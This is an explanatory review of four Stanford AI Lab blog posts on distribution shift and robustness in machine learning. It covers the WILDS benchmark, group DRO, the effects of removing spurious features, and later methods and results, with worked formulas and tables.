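# Stanford AI Lab Blog posts on distribution shift and robustness

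## The blog, its four posts and the problem they address

On the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL) Blog, members of Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory explain their research to the public. Between January 2021 and April 2022, the blog published four posts on a common problem in machine learning. A model can answer correctly most of the time when its developers test it, but do badly on data from somewhere new, or on one group of people or images that was already in the data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A model is *robust* if it still performs well under such a shift.

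According to the Stanford AI Lab, its blog opened in November 2018 with a post by Andrey Kurenkov and Michelle Lee. The lab then had 18 faculty, 16 affiliated faculty and hundreds of students, and it wanted to make their work accessible to readers outside academic and technical circles. The lab's students, faculty and researchers write the posts. The lab lists Dorsa Sadigh as the blog's faculty adviser, along with an editorial board of five.

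The Stanford AI Lab asks contributors to check with the editors that their paper is a good fit, then send a draft. One or two editors comment, the author revises, and after a round or two the author submits the finished text through the code-hosting site GitHub. The lab's current guide requires a co-author from its own or affiliated faculty, and a paper that has passed or is undergoing peer review. The post should appear before the conference or within about six months of it. The guide links to posts from 2025, so the rules may have been different in 2021, though all four posts would have met the six-month rule.

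The blog's editors comment on structure, clarity, grammar and typos, and mostly rely on peer review for the science. The Stanford AI Lab also tells contributors to avoid criticizing research, since the blog exists to showcase it. It therefore makes sense to read a post as researchers' account of their own work. The four posts are still fairly frank, and two of them report disappointing results plainly.

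### The four posts

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2021) examines what happens when developers delete a misleading feature from the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Erik Jones and colleagues found that letting a model decline to answer when unsure can widen the gap between groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool that searches for groups on which a model fails. The dates below come from the blog's index.

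| Post | Date | Authors of the paper | Research group | Underlying paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* | January 24, 2021 | Khani and Liang | Percy Liang | Same title, FAccT 2021 |
| *WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* | July 19, 2021 | Koh and colleagues (23 authors, including Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang) | Percy Liang, with many collaborators | Same title, ICML 2021 |
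| *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* | October 13, 2021 | Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Ananya Kumar and Percy Liang | Percy Liang | Same title, ICLR 2021 |
| *Discovering the systematic errors made by machine learning models* | April 7, 2022 | Eyuboglu and colleagues (eight authors) | Christopher Ré and James Zou | *Domino: Discovering Systematic Errors with Cross-Modal Embeddings*, ICLR 2022 |

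FAccT is a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and ICML and ICLR are two of the main machine learning conferences. A post may be written by only some of its paper's authors. Fereshte Khani almost certainly wrote the first post alone, since its acknowledgements are in the first person singular and include thanks to Percy Liang, the paper's only other author, and to two of the blog's editors.

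There is little record of how widely the four posts spread. The Stanford AI Lab tells subscribers that it announces new posts by email, Twitter and RSS. The Domino team also published a longer version of its post on the site of Ré's group, five days before the SAIL post. A few web searches found no reposts of the four and no press coverage of them. An earlier SAIL post, Zhang's *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (2020), which described models that adjust to a new user's handwriting, also ran on the Berkeley AI Research blog and the news site AIhub. Synced's *WILDS* (2020), the closest thing to press coverage of the four, reported on the WILDS paper seven months before the WILDS post appeared. Researchers tend to cite a paper rather than the blog post about it, so the reception of the four posts' claims has to be traced mainly through later research on the same questions.

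### When the test data stop resembling the training data

Much of machine learning assumes that training and test data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every example in both sets is drawn separately from one fixed distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$. Developers usually approximate this by collecting examples, shuffling them, and splitting them into training and test sets. Accuracy on the test set is then a fair estimate of accuracy on further examples from the same source.

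A model that diagnoses patients from chest X-rays might be built on records from three hospitals. A random split puts patients from all three into both the training and test sets. The test score then indicates how well the model is likely to do on future patients at those three hospitals, but not on patients elsewhere. A fourth hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients, or doctors who order X-rays for different reasons. The WILDS post on the Stanford AI Lab Blog includes much the same example and cites a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues of a model that detects pneumonia.

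Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe the failure of the assumption in terms of *domains*. A domain is the source of a data point, such as a hospital, a camera or a region. Let $P_s$ be the distribution of inputs and answers in the source domain, where the model learned, and $P_t$ the distribution in the target domain, where its users apply it. There is a shift whenever

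$$P_s \neq P_t.$$

A low error in the source domain puts no limit on the error in the target domain without a further assumption about how the two domains are related.

The WILDS team distinguishes two kinds of shift. In *domain generalization*, the model has to do well on domains absent from the training data, such as the fourth hospital. In *subpopulation shift*, the training data includes every group in the test data, but in different proportions, and researchers judge the model by the group on which it does worst. The team's example is models that flag toxic comments online. These models do well on average but poorly on comments that mention certain demographic groups. They may, for instance, flag a harmless comment because it mentions Black people. The training data included such comments, but there were too few of them or they had too little influence on the result.

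A little notation makes the difference exact. Suppose each domain or group $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, and that the training and test data mix these in proportions $q_d$ and $r_d$:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d P_d, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d r_d P_d.$$

In domain generalization, the test data come from domains absent from training ($q_d = 0$). In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, so $r_d$ is above zero only where $q_d$ is too. Subpopulation shift looks easier in theory because the developers have at least some examples from every test domain. A real dataset can involve both problems. In one WILDS task, which uses satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images, and the model must also do well in every region of the world.

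### How an average hides a group

Standard training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Now sort the examples into groups, where group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and an average loss of $\hat R_g(f)$. The ERM objective is then the same thing as

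$$\min_f \; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, \hat R_g(f),$$

so a group that supplies 5% of the data gets 5% of the weight. If the model can lower the loss of a large group slightly by giving up on a small one, ERM will often favor the trade.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues in Liang's group developed for neural networks in 2020, replaces the average with a maximum:

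$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \hat R_g(f).$$

The formula no longer depends on group sizes. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so minimizing this maximum also minimizes the loss under the worst possible mixture of the groups. The method therefore suits subpopulation shift, where the future mixture is unknown. It offers no such guarantee for a hospital that contributed no data.

The two objectives can differ greatly. Suppose a hospital tests two diagnosis models on 1,000 patients, 950 adults and 50 children.

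| | Adults (950) | Children (50) | All patients | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 931 correct (98%) | 20 correct (40%) | 951 correct (95.1%) | 40% |
| Model B | 893 correct (94%) | 47 correct (94%) | 940 correct (94.0%) | 94% |

If the loss is the share of wrong answers and the training data look like the test data, model A is better under ERM, with 4.9% errors against 6.0%. Model B is better under group DRO, because its error rate in the worst group is 6% rather than 60%. *Worst-group accuracy*, in the last column, is the accuracy on the group the model handles least well. Someone who saw only the overall figures would pick model A and have no reason to suspect a problem. But model A's accuracy would fall to 69% at a clinic where half the patients are children, and to 40% at a children's hospital. The Stanford AI Lab's Domino post, titled *Discovering systematic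 errors with cross-modal embeddings* on its own page, has a similar warning about using a model that underperforms on younger patients in a pediatric hospital.

Gaps of this size are easy to produce with real images. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a model to detect neckties in photos of celebrities, which they selected so that neckties and eyeglasses usually appeared together. They report that the model was right for 99.1% of all people without a necktie, but for only 51.9% of those wearing eyeglasses. (The code printed with the example seems to count the wrong answers for the eyeglasses group, in which case the correct figure is 48.1%.) Both figures can be true only if people with eyeglasses made up no more than about 2% of those without a necktie. The example shows that high overall accuracy can hide a failure on a small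 group, but it is little evidence of how common such failures are, because the researchers built this one on purpose.

Group DRO requires developers to know in advance which groups matter and to have a group label for every training example. These labels can be expensive, as the Stanford AI Lab post on selective classification notes. Group DRO can also fail when a very large neural network fits every training example almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the average and the maximum are nearly equal and group DRO has nothing left to correct, even if the model still does badly on new members of the small group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularization, which limits how closely the model may fit the training data.

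### The connection to AI safety

Distribution shift has been a topic in AI safety research for about a decade. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early attempt to turn worries about AI accidents into practical research problems. It listed five, including robustness to distributional shift. One example was a cleaning robot whose habits are fine in an office but dangerous on a factory floor. The concern was that a system in unfamiliar surroundings may perform badly, and that it may do so with full confidence, so nobody steps in.

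The same reasoning applies to safety testing in general. Developers test a system in some situations and release it into others, but a good result is strong evidence only about situations like those they tested. Liu and colleagues cite reported cases in which distribution shifts led to malfunctions in self-driving systems, inappropriate responses from language models and medical misdiagnosis.

In their survey, they try to go beyond analogy. They sort the causes of distribution shift into selection bias (the training data misrepresent the population), spurious correlation (a pattern in the training data that changes later) and label shift (the mix of correct answers changes). They then look for two kinds of link to safety. In the first, a method that handles a given shift also helps achieve a safety goal. In the second, a shift and a safety problem have matching definitions, and researchers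 can use methods for either one on the other.

How much this helps depends on what counts as safety, and the survey defines it broadly. Its first worked example connects selection bias to data pruning, which means training on a small part of a dataset without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues count that as safety because cheaper training lets more researchers examine advanced models. This is far from the older concern about the robot on the factory floor. Their pairing of spurious correlation with *inner alignment*, or whether a model has learned the goal its developers trained it for, is closer. An X-ray model that has learned to spot the chest drain used to treat a disease, instead of the disease itself, is a modest example of misalignment. It scores well when the drain and the disease appear together, but misses untreated patients.

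## The WILDS benchmark and progress on it

WILDS is a benchmark, a shared set of test problems for comparing methods, with ten datasets. Researchers had designed the necktie detector's training data to make it fail, but the WILDS team wanted to study failures that nobody had deliberately caused.

In the July 2021 post on the Stanford AI Lab Blog, the team made three main claims. Robustness to synthetic shifts, which researchers create by altering data, does not necessarily carry over to real shifts. Models trained in the standard way lose a lot of accuracy under real shifts, and existing methods for training robust models do not consistently beat ERM. The team had its own measurements for the last two claims. For the first, it relied on earlier work, including a paper by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues on a method that helped on a standard image dataset but consistently hurt performance on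 satellite images.

### What is in the benchmark

Each data point in WILDS has an input, a correct answer and a label for its domain. In Camelyon17, the input is a small image of lymph node tissue, the answer is whether it contains a tumor, and the domain is one of five hospitals. iWildCam has photos of 182 animal species from 323 motion-triggered cameras. In FMoW, the model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, and the domain is the year and region. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and the domain is which of eight demographic identities the comment mentions. The other six datasets cover treated cells, molecules, wheat fields, poverty mapping, product reviews and computer code.

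The post lists two criteria for choosing a dataset. The shift had to be realistic, which the team judged with specialists in each field, and it had to cause a large drop in performance. In their paper, Koh and colleagues add that the problem should be solvable, since no model can cope with every shift. They therefore included training data from several domains. For instance, a model trained on slides from three hospitals may learn to ignore the exact color of the tissue stain.

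### Measuring what a shift costs

Researchers usually measure the drop by testing a model on fresh data from its training domains, testing it again on the new domains, and subtracting the second score from the first. But the new domains may be harder in themselves. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photos of fields, trained on photos from Europe and tested on photos from North America. If the wheat in the test photos grows more densely, its heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on North American photos would score lower.

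Write $S(P \to Q)$ for the score of a model trained on data from $P$ and tested on data from $Q$. The usual gap is then the sum of two parts:

$$S(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{train}}) - S(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{test}}) = \underbrace{S(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{train}}) - S(P_{\text{test}} \to P_{\text{test}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{S(P_{\text{test}} \to P_{\text{test}}) - S(P_{\text{train}} \to P_{\text{test}})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

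To measure directly how much the shift lowers performance, the team would have needed as much training data from the test domains as from the original ones, which it did not have. For FMoW and several other datasets, it instead replaced some of the training data with data from the test domains and compared the resulting model with the original on the same kind of test data.

The team used the simple subtraction for iWildCam, where cameras were split at random between the training and test sets, so the two sets should be about equally hard. It did the same for Camelyon17, but this is less safe because one hospital out of five could easily be harder than the rest. For CivilComments, the team compared accuracy on all comments with accuracy on the worst group, which doesn't control for difficulty either.

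### The datasets that the team rejected

The team also examined some realistic shifts that it left out of WILDS. One dataset recorded pedestrian stops by New York police, and the task was to predict whether someone stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly by race and location. A shortage of training data from the groups with the worst results was not the cause, because accuracy did not improve when the team trained models specifically on those groups. Black and Hispanic pedestrians also made up over 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for some groups were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

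On a driving dataset, the team found no substantial drop in performance across weather, times of day or locations when the model only had to identify which kinds of object were in view. Other researchers had found drops on the same data for harder tasks, such as locating the objects. Several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews reduced performance only modestly. Performance did differ between cell types on data about where proteins bind to DNA, but no model the team tried could handle all the cell types at once, even with training data from each.

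WILDS included only datasets with a large gap, so its ten datasets are not evidence of how common such gaps are. The post describes distribution shifts as ubiquitous, which is plausible, but if ten realistic shifts were picked at random, several might well do little damage. WILDS does show that large drops in performance occur in fields as different as pathology, ecology and content moderation.

### How ERM and three alternatives did

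The table lists the scores Koh and colleagues report for four of the datasets. The last four columns are out-of-distribution scores. The measure for iWildCam is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications into a score for each species and then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
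|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 (all comments) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

CORAL and IRM both add a penalty to the ERM objective. CORAL penalizes a network if the averages and covariances of its internal features differ between domains. IRM penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. CORAL scored higher than ERM on two of the nine datasets where the team tried it, IRM on one of nine, and group DRO on one of ten. Some of the losses are within the noise. On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs, so its lead over group DRO there is weak evidence that it works better. IRM's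 score on iWildCam was about half of ERM's, which is too large a gap to attribute to noise.

The comparison is a little unfair to the alternatives. Researchers designed CORAL for cases where unlabeled data from the test domain are available, and group DRO for subpopulation shift. CivilComments is the only WILDS dataset with a pure subpopulation shift, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on it by 14 points.

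Most of group DRO's lead on CivilComments seems to come from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in training. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) reported 66.6% for ERM in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* once they balanced the two classes. Koh and colleagues had earlier attributed the gains from CORAL and IRM to their software, which showed the models more minority-group examples.

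### Satellite images of Africa and the Americas

FMoW is the satellite-image task that combines both kinds of shift. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and there are far fewer images of Africa than of the Americas. In the example that Koh and colleagues use to illustrate the benchmark, a model classified 55.3% of the later images correctly in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Out of 1,000 images from each region, that is 553 correct answers against 328. FMoW's official score is accuracy in the worst region, so this model gets 32.8%. (The 32.3% in the table is an average over several training runs.)

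A shortage of African images in the training data can't fully explain the gap, because the difference between regions appeared only when the team also tested on later years. Developers who checked each region with held-out images from the training period would have found nothing wrong until the model was in use. When the team mixed images from the later period into the training data, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%. Much of the problem therefore came from changes over time, which affected some regions more than others. This may also be partly why group DRO didn't help on FMoW, since it can only correct gaps that are visible in the training data.

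### Training twice to find the neglected group

The WILDS post mentions several methods that researchers had already developed with the benchmark. One came from the same Stanford circle. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, wanted the benefits of group DRO without having to label the group of every training example. Their method has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary ERM model for a limited time, and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$.
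2. Train a new model on all the data, but count each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_f \; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell\big(f(x),y\big)$$

The idea is that a model trained only briefly learns the easy pattern that holds for most examples, so its mistakes, which form the error set, point to the groups where the pattern fails. In Waterbirds, one of the test datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The group with the worst results made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set, which included 87.5% of the group. Which members it included hardly mattered, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when the researchers swapped every example in the error set for a random one from the same group.

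| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair color) | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

These are worst-group accuracies. On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset.

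The method also needs some group labels, because the researchers chose its settings, such as $\lambda$ and the length of the first stage, with a validation set in which every example had one. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%, below plain ERM. The validation set can be small (119 labeled images were enough on Waterbirds), but somebody still has to know which groups to label. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues also point out that on CivilComments, simply balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO. The method is a real advance for known groups in the training data. It is weaker evidence against the WILDS team's skepticism about robust training, because CivilComments was the only WILDS dataset it was tried on, and the researchers left new domains to future work.

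### Adding unlabeled data

Hospitals and camera networks collect far more images than people can label. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten datasets and keeps the original tests. They tried seven methods for learning from this data. Some train a network to produce similar features in every domain. Others train it on its own predictions, or first train it on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words.

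Most of these methods did no better than ERM. The clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, ERM scored 70.8% at the new hospital, and 82.0% after the team randomly altered the training images, including their colors. SwAV, which first learned from unlabeled images from the new hospital, reached 91.4%, within a point of its score at the familiar hospitals. This suggests that the original drop had little to do with the new hospital's images being harder to classify. It probably helped that the researchers had a good idea of how the hospitals differed, since color changes imitate differences in staining. On FMoW, the best method raised worst-region accuracy only from 34.8% to 37.8%.

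Adding about 819,000 unlabeled photos from other cameras did not improve results on iWildCam. Labeling the same photos raised ERM's score from 32.2 to 44.0, so they contained useful information that the methods using unlabeled data failed to extract.

This study is also the best test of the claim about synthetic shifts, and in it, success on a synthetic shift was a poor guide to success on the real ones in WILDS. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, a popular benchmark in which a model must transfer from photographs to sketches, and all but CORAL beat ERM there. FixMatch, which trains a model on its own predictions, did very well on the sketches but worse than ERM on both Camelyon17 and FMoW.

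### Starting from a foundation model

Larger gains came from starting with a *foundation model*, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, a step called fine-tuning. CLIP, the most relevant one here, learned from pairs of images and captions on the internet. The WILDS rules put entries that use outside data or other network designs on a separate leaderboard, so these results are not evidence about training methods alone.

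By the end of 2022, large pretrained models held the top places on iWildCam. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) introduced FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same kind of image-and-caption objective used to pretrain it, and compared FLYP with the leaders. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record again.

| Method on iWildCam | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
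| ERM, original baseline | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| ERM, large vision transformer | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model Soups (combines over 70 fine-tuned models) | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| FLYP | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |
| AutoFT | 63.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 |

The score on new cameras rose by 21 points, while the gap shrank by only 4.5. Most of the improvement came from models getting better at recognizing animals anywhere, which fits the disputed finding that accuracy on new data tends to rise with accuracy on familiar data. Plain ERM on a large pretrained model scored 41.4, higher than every specialized method that Choi and colleagues list for the smaller standard network.

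AutoFT automates the choice of training objective. A search program tries different weightings of nine losses and penalties, fine-tunes the model briefly with each, and scores the result on up to 1,000 labeled photos from cameras in neither the training set nor the test set. It then does the full fine-tuning with the best weighting. In tests with a smaller CLIP model, choosing the weighting with photos from the training cameras instead lowered the score on new cameras from 38.3 to 35.8. The program also has to search again for each task, because an objective it found on FMoW was barely better than ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam.

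On FMoW, Choi and colleagues reached 51.8% accuracy in the worst region, compared with 32.3% for the original baseline. But Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 58.7% with a much smaller model by training it on labeled images from the later years. If developers can get labels from the place or time where they will use a model, those labels may still help more than a better pretrained model.

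Another Stanford AI Lab post, from Chelsea Finn's group, reports a similar benefit from broad data in robotics. The researchers trained a model on robot videos of a few tasks in one setting, along with many videos of people handling objects. The model learned to judge whether two videos showed the same task, and the researchers used its output as the reward for a robot trying to copy a human demonstration. Adding the human videos raised success by over 20 points in unseen environments and by a similar amount on unseen tasks. Extra unlabeled images from other cameras had not improved results on iWildCam, but the human videos were labeled by task. The evidence is narrower than that from WILDS. The researchers built the three unseen environments themselves by changing the viewpoint, colors and arrangement of objects, so the WILDS team's warning about synthetic shifts applies.

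### WILDS in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether anyone has since beaten AutoFT's scores, because recent papers tend to use WILDS for narrower comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the best results on new data among the methods it compares on both iWildCam and FMoW, but it uses a smaller CLIP model than AutoFT used for its records. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a lighter version of the iWildCam test and does not present its scores as comparable with the leaderboard's. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) makes a similar disclaimer for Camelyon17.

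The benchmark looks dormant. The WILDS website still describes it as under active development, but as of April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed the last code change as January 2024. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) uses a copy of Camelyon17 from another site because the official download server was unreachable.

The same paper reruns the ERM baseline on Camelyon17. The model scored 96.6% on new images from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. The original finding about standard training therefore still holds for that kind of model, though the size of the drop depends a good deal on the hospital. Similarly, *PRISM* (2026) tests eight newer foundation models for pathology on every pairing of a training hospital with a different test hospital, and finds that how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy depended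 mostly on the test hospital. Camelyon17's official score comes from a single test hospital, so a high score is limited evidence of how well a model will do at another.

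## Spurious features and whether removing them helps

Most of the progress on WILDS came from larger pretrained models and better data. Developers who know which misleading pattern a model has picked up can try the more direct approach of deleting it. For example, they might mask the word "Muslim" in comments before training a toxicity model, or cut the backgrounds out of photos. A *spurious feature* correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, unlike a *core feature*, which does.

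Fereshte Khani's post for the Stanford AI Lab argues that deleting a spurious feature can lower accuracy. Researchers already had two explanations for such drops. The core features may be poor, as in a blurred photo where the background helps identify the object. Or the deletion may also remove core features, for instance if an attempt to hide a weightlifter's gender also hides the weights. Khani and Liang set up a problem with neither flaw and show that accuracy can still fall, which they attribute to a shortage of training data.

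### Too many ways to fit the data

The setting is linear regression without noise. Each example has $d$ core features $z$, which fix both the answer and the spurious feature:

$$y = \theta^{\star\top} z, \qquad s = \beta^{\star\top} z.$$

$s$ can be computed from $z$, so it adds no information, and deleting it leaves $z$ intact. The *core model* predicts $y$ from $z$ alone. The *full model* also uses $s$, with weight $w$.

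There are fewer training examples than features, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure settles which one the model gets. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. The full model therefore solves

$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + w^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\top z_i + w s_i = y_i \text{ for every training example } i,$$

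and the core model solves the same problem with $w = 0$. Even a redundant feature matters here, because it changes which perfect fit has the smallest norm. Two weights of 1 have a sum of squares of 2, while a single weight of 2 has 4.

The post's example has one training point, $z = [1,0,0]$. The true weights are $\theta^\star = [2,2,2]$ and the spurious weights are $\beta^\star = [1,2,-2]$, so $y = 2$ and $s = 1$. The core model learns $[2,0,0]$, since nothing in the data gives it a reason to use the last two features. The full model splits the work, with a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. Substituting the formula for $s$ shows what it has really learned:

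$$\hat y = z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3) = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3.$$

It behaves like a model with weights $[2,2,-2]$, which is exactly right about the second feature and badly wrong about the third.

| Test point | Right answer | Full model | Core model | Deleting $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[0,1,0]$ | 2 | 2 (error 0) | 0 (error 2) | hurts |
| $[0,0,1]$ | 2 | −2 (error 4) | 0 (error 2) | helps |

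The post's prose gets this backwards. It says that removing the spurious feature reduces the error for test data that vary a lot on the second feature and increases it for data that vary a lot on the third. The paper's prose makes the same mistake, but the caption to its example and the remarks after its main theorem give the correct direction. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

### When deletion hurts

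Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions in which the training data vary. Both models are perfect in those directions, so only the unseen ones matter. Write $a = (I-\Pi)\theta^\star$ and $b = (I-\Pi)\beta^\star$ for the unseen parts of the true and spurious weights, and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ for the way features vary in the test group. The full model gives the spurious feature the weight

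$$\hat w = \frac{\beta^{\star\top}\Pi\theta^\star}{1+\beta^{\star\top}\Pi\beta^\star}.$$

The core model's expected squared error is $a^\top\Sigma a$, and the full model's is $(a-\hat w b)^\top\Sigma(a-\hat w b)$. Subtracting one from the other gives Khani and Liang's condition. Deleting $s$ increases the error exactly when $\hat w$ and $a^\top\Sigma b$ have the same sign and

$$|\hat w| < \frac{2\,|a^\top\Sigma b|}{b^\top\Sigma b}.$$

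The full model extrapolates the relationship between $s$ and the answer to directions that the training data doesn't cover. Deleting $s$ hurts if the relationship roughly holds in those directions, and helps if it is much weaker or reversed. The result depends on $\Sigma$, so the same deletion can help one group and harm another.

In the worked example, deletion therefore helps when $\Sigma_{22} + 2\Sigma_{23} < 3\Sigma_{33}$. The paper gives a different inequality, $2\Sigma_{23} + 3\Sigma_{22} \le \Sigma_{33}$, which looks like a mistake. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 16 for the full model and 8 for the core model, so deletion helps even though the paper's inequality does not hold.

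Khani and Liang show that even when a dataset is balanced so that the spurious feature and the answer are independent, removing the feature can either help or hurt. In one of their examples, the spurious feature $s$ equals 1 for both training points and both test points, while the answers in each set are 1 and 0. The feature is useless for telling the answers apart, but the full model still gives it a weight of 1/3. The full model's mean squared error on the test points is 0.94, against 0.5 for the core model. More generally, for almost any list of answers and spurious values, they can construct one test set on which removing the feature helps and another on which removing it hurts. The same is true if the spurious feature and the answer depend on separate core features.

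Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In an example with two spurious features, removing one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

### Earrings and lipstick

To test whether these findings hold on real data, Khani and Liang trained a two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units to predict whether a celebrity in a photo was wearing lipstick. They used 1,000 labeled photos from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The spurious feature was a yes-or-no variable for earrings, which they gave the network alongside the pixels.

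| Group | Share of photos | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Deleting the variable lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy, the usual standard for subpopulation shift, by almost 26 points. By that standard, the deletion was a clear success. The full model was also fragile, and its accuracy fell to 66.7% when Khani and Liang counted a prediction as correct only if it stayed correct with the earrings variable flipped. The paper's title is accurate, but a reader who saw only the title could easily draw the wrong advice from it.

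In their experiment on toxic comments, masking identity terms lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0% and greatly narrowed the gaps between terms. But accuracy on toxic comments containing the word "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on harmless ones rose by 19. The model had apparently been treating the word as a sign of toxicity. Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth having, since the human labelers had made the same mistake and marked "username is gay" as toxic.

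Khani and Liang propose *robust self-training* as a remedy. They train the full model on the labeled data, use it to label many unlabeled examples, and then train a new model on all the data with the spurious feature removed. In the linear setting, with enough unlabeled data, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the full model, but changing $s$ no longer affects it. It therefore also makes the full model's mistakes. In the worked example, it would learn $[2,2,-2]$ and still be off by 4 on the third feature. The neural network did better than the theory predicts, recovering most of the lost average accuracy and keeping nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings. On the toxic comments, self-training added only 0.6 points.

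### What developers can take from this

The theorem proves that a clean deletion can hurt, but not that it often does. Developers also can't use the condition as a test, because it depends on the true weights in directions that their data do not cover. The experiments are small too, with 1,000 labeled photos in one case and 500 labeled comments in the other. The toxicity model was a logistic regression, so it provides little evidence about deep networks. In a third experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the full and core models shrank as Khani and Liang increased the training set from 500 to 50,000 examples. The safest advice is to measure accuracy for each group before and after deleting anything. These results do not justify a general policy of leaving spurious features in.

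Whether removing a spurious feature helps also depends on the kind of feature. A director's name in a film review can change without affecting whether the review is positive, so a model loses nothing essential by ignoring it. Models often rely too heavily on words such as "not", but they need those words to interpret many sentences correctly.

Later researchers have tried to keep the spurious feature and control how a model uses it. In *last-layer retraining*, developers train a network normally, freeze everything except the final layer, and retrain that layer on a small dataset in which the spurious correlation does not hold. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that this step, which takes little compute, could match much more elaborate methods on standard tests. This suggests that the networks had already learned the core features but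 gave the spurious ones too much weight. The retraining data are usually balanced across groups. Khani and Liang's result on balanced data doesn't contradict this finding, since a method can work well on the datasets people try even if it has no guarantee. But balancing the data requires knowing the groups, and retraining the last layer can't supply a core feature that the network never learned.

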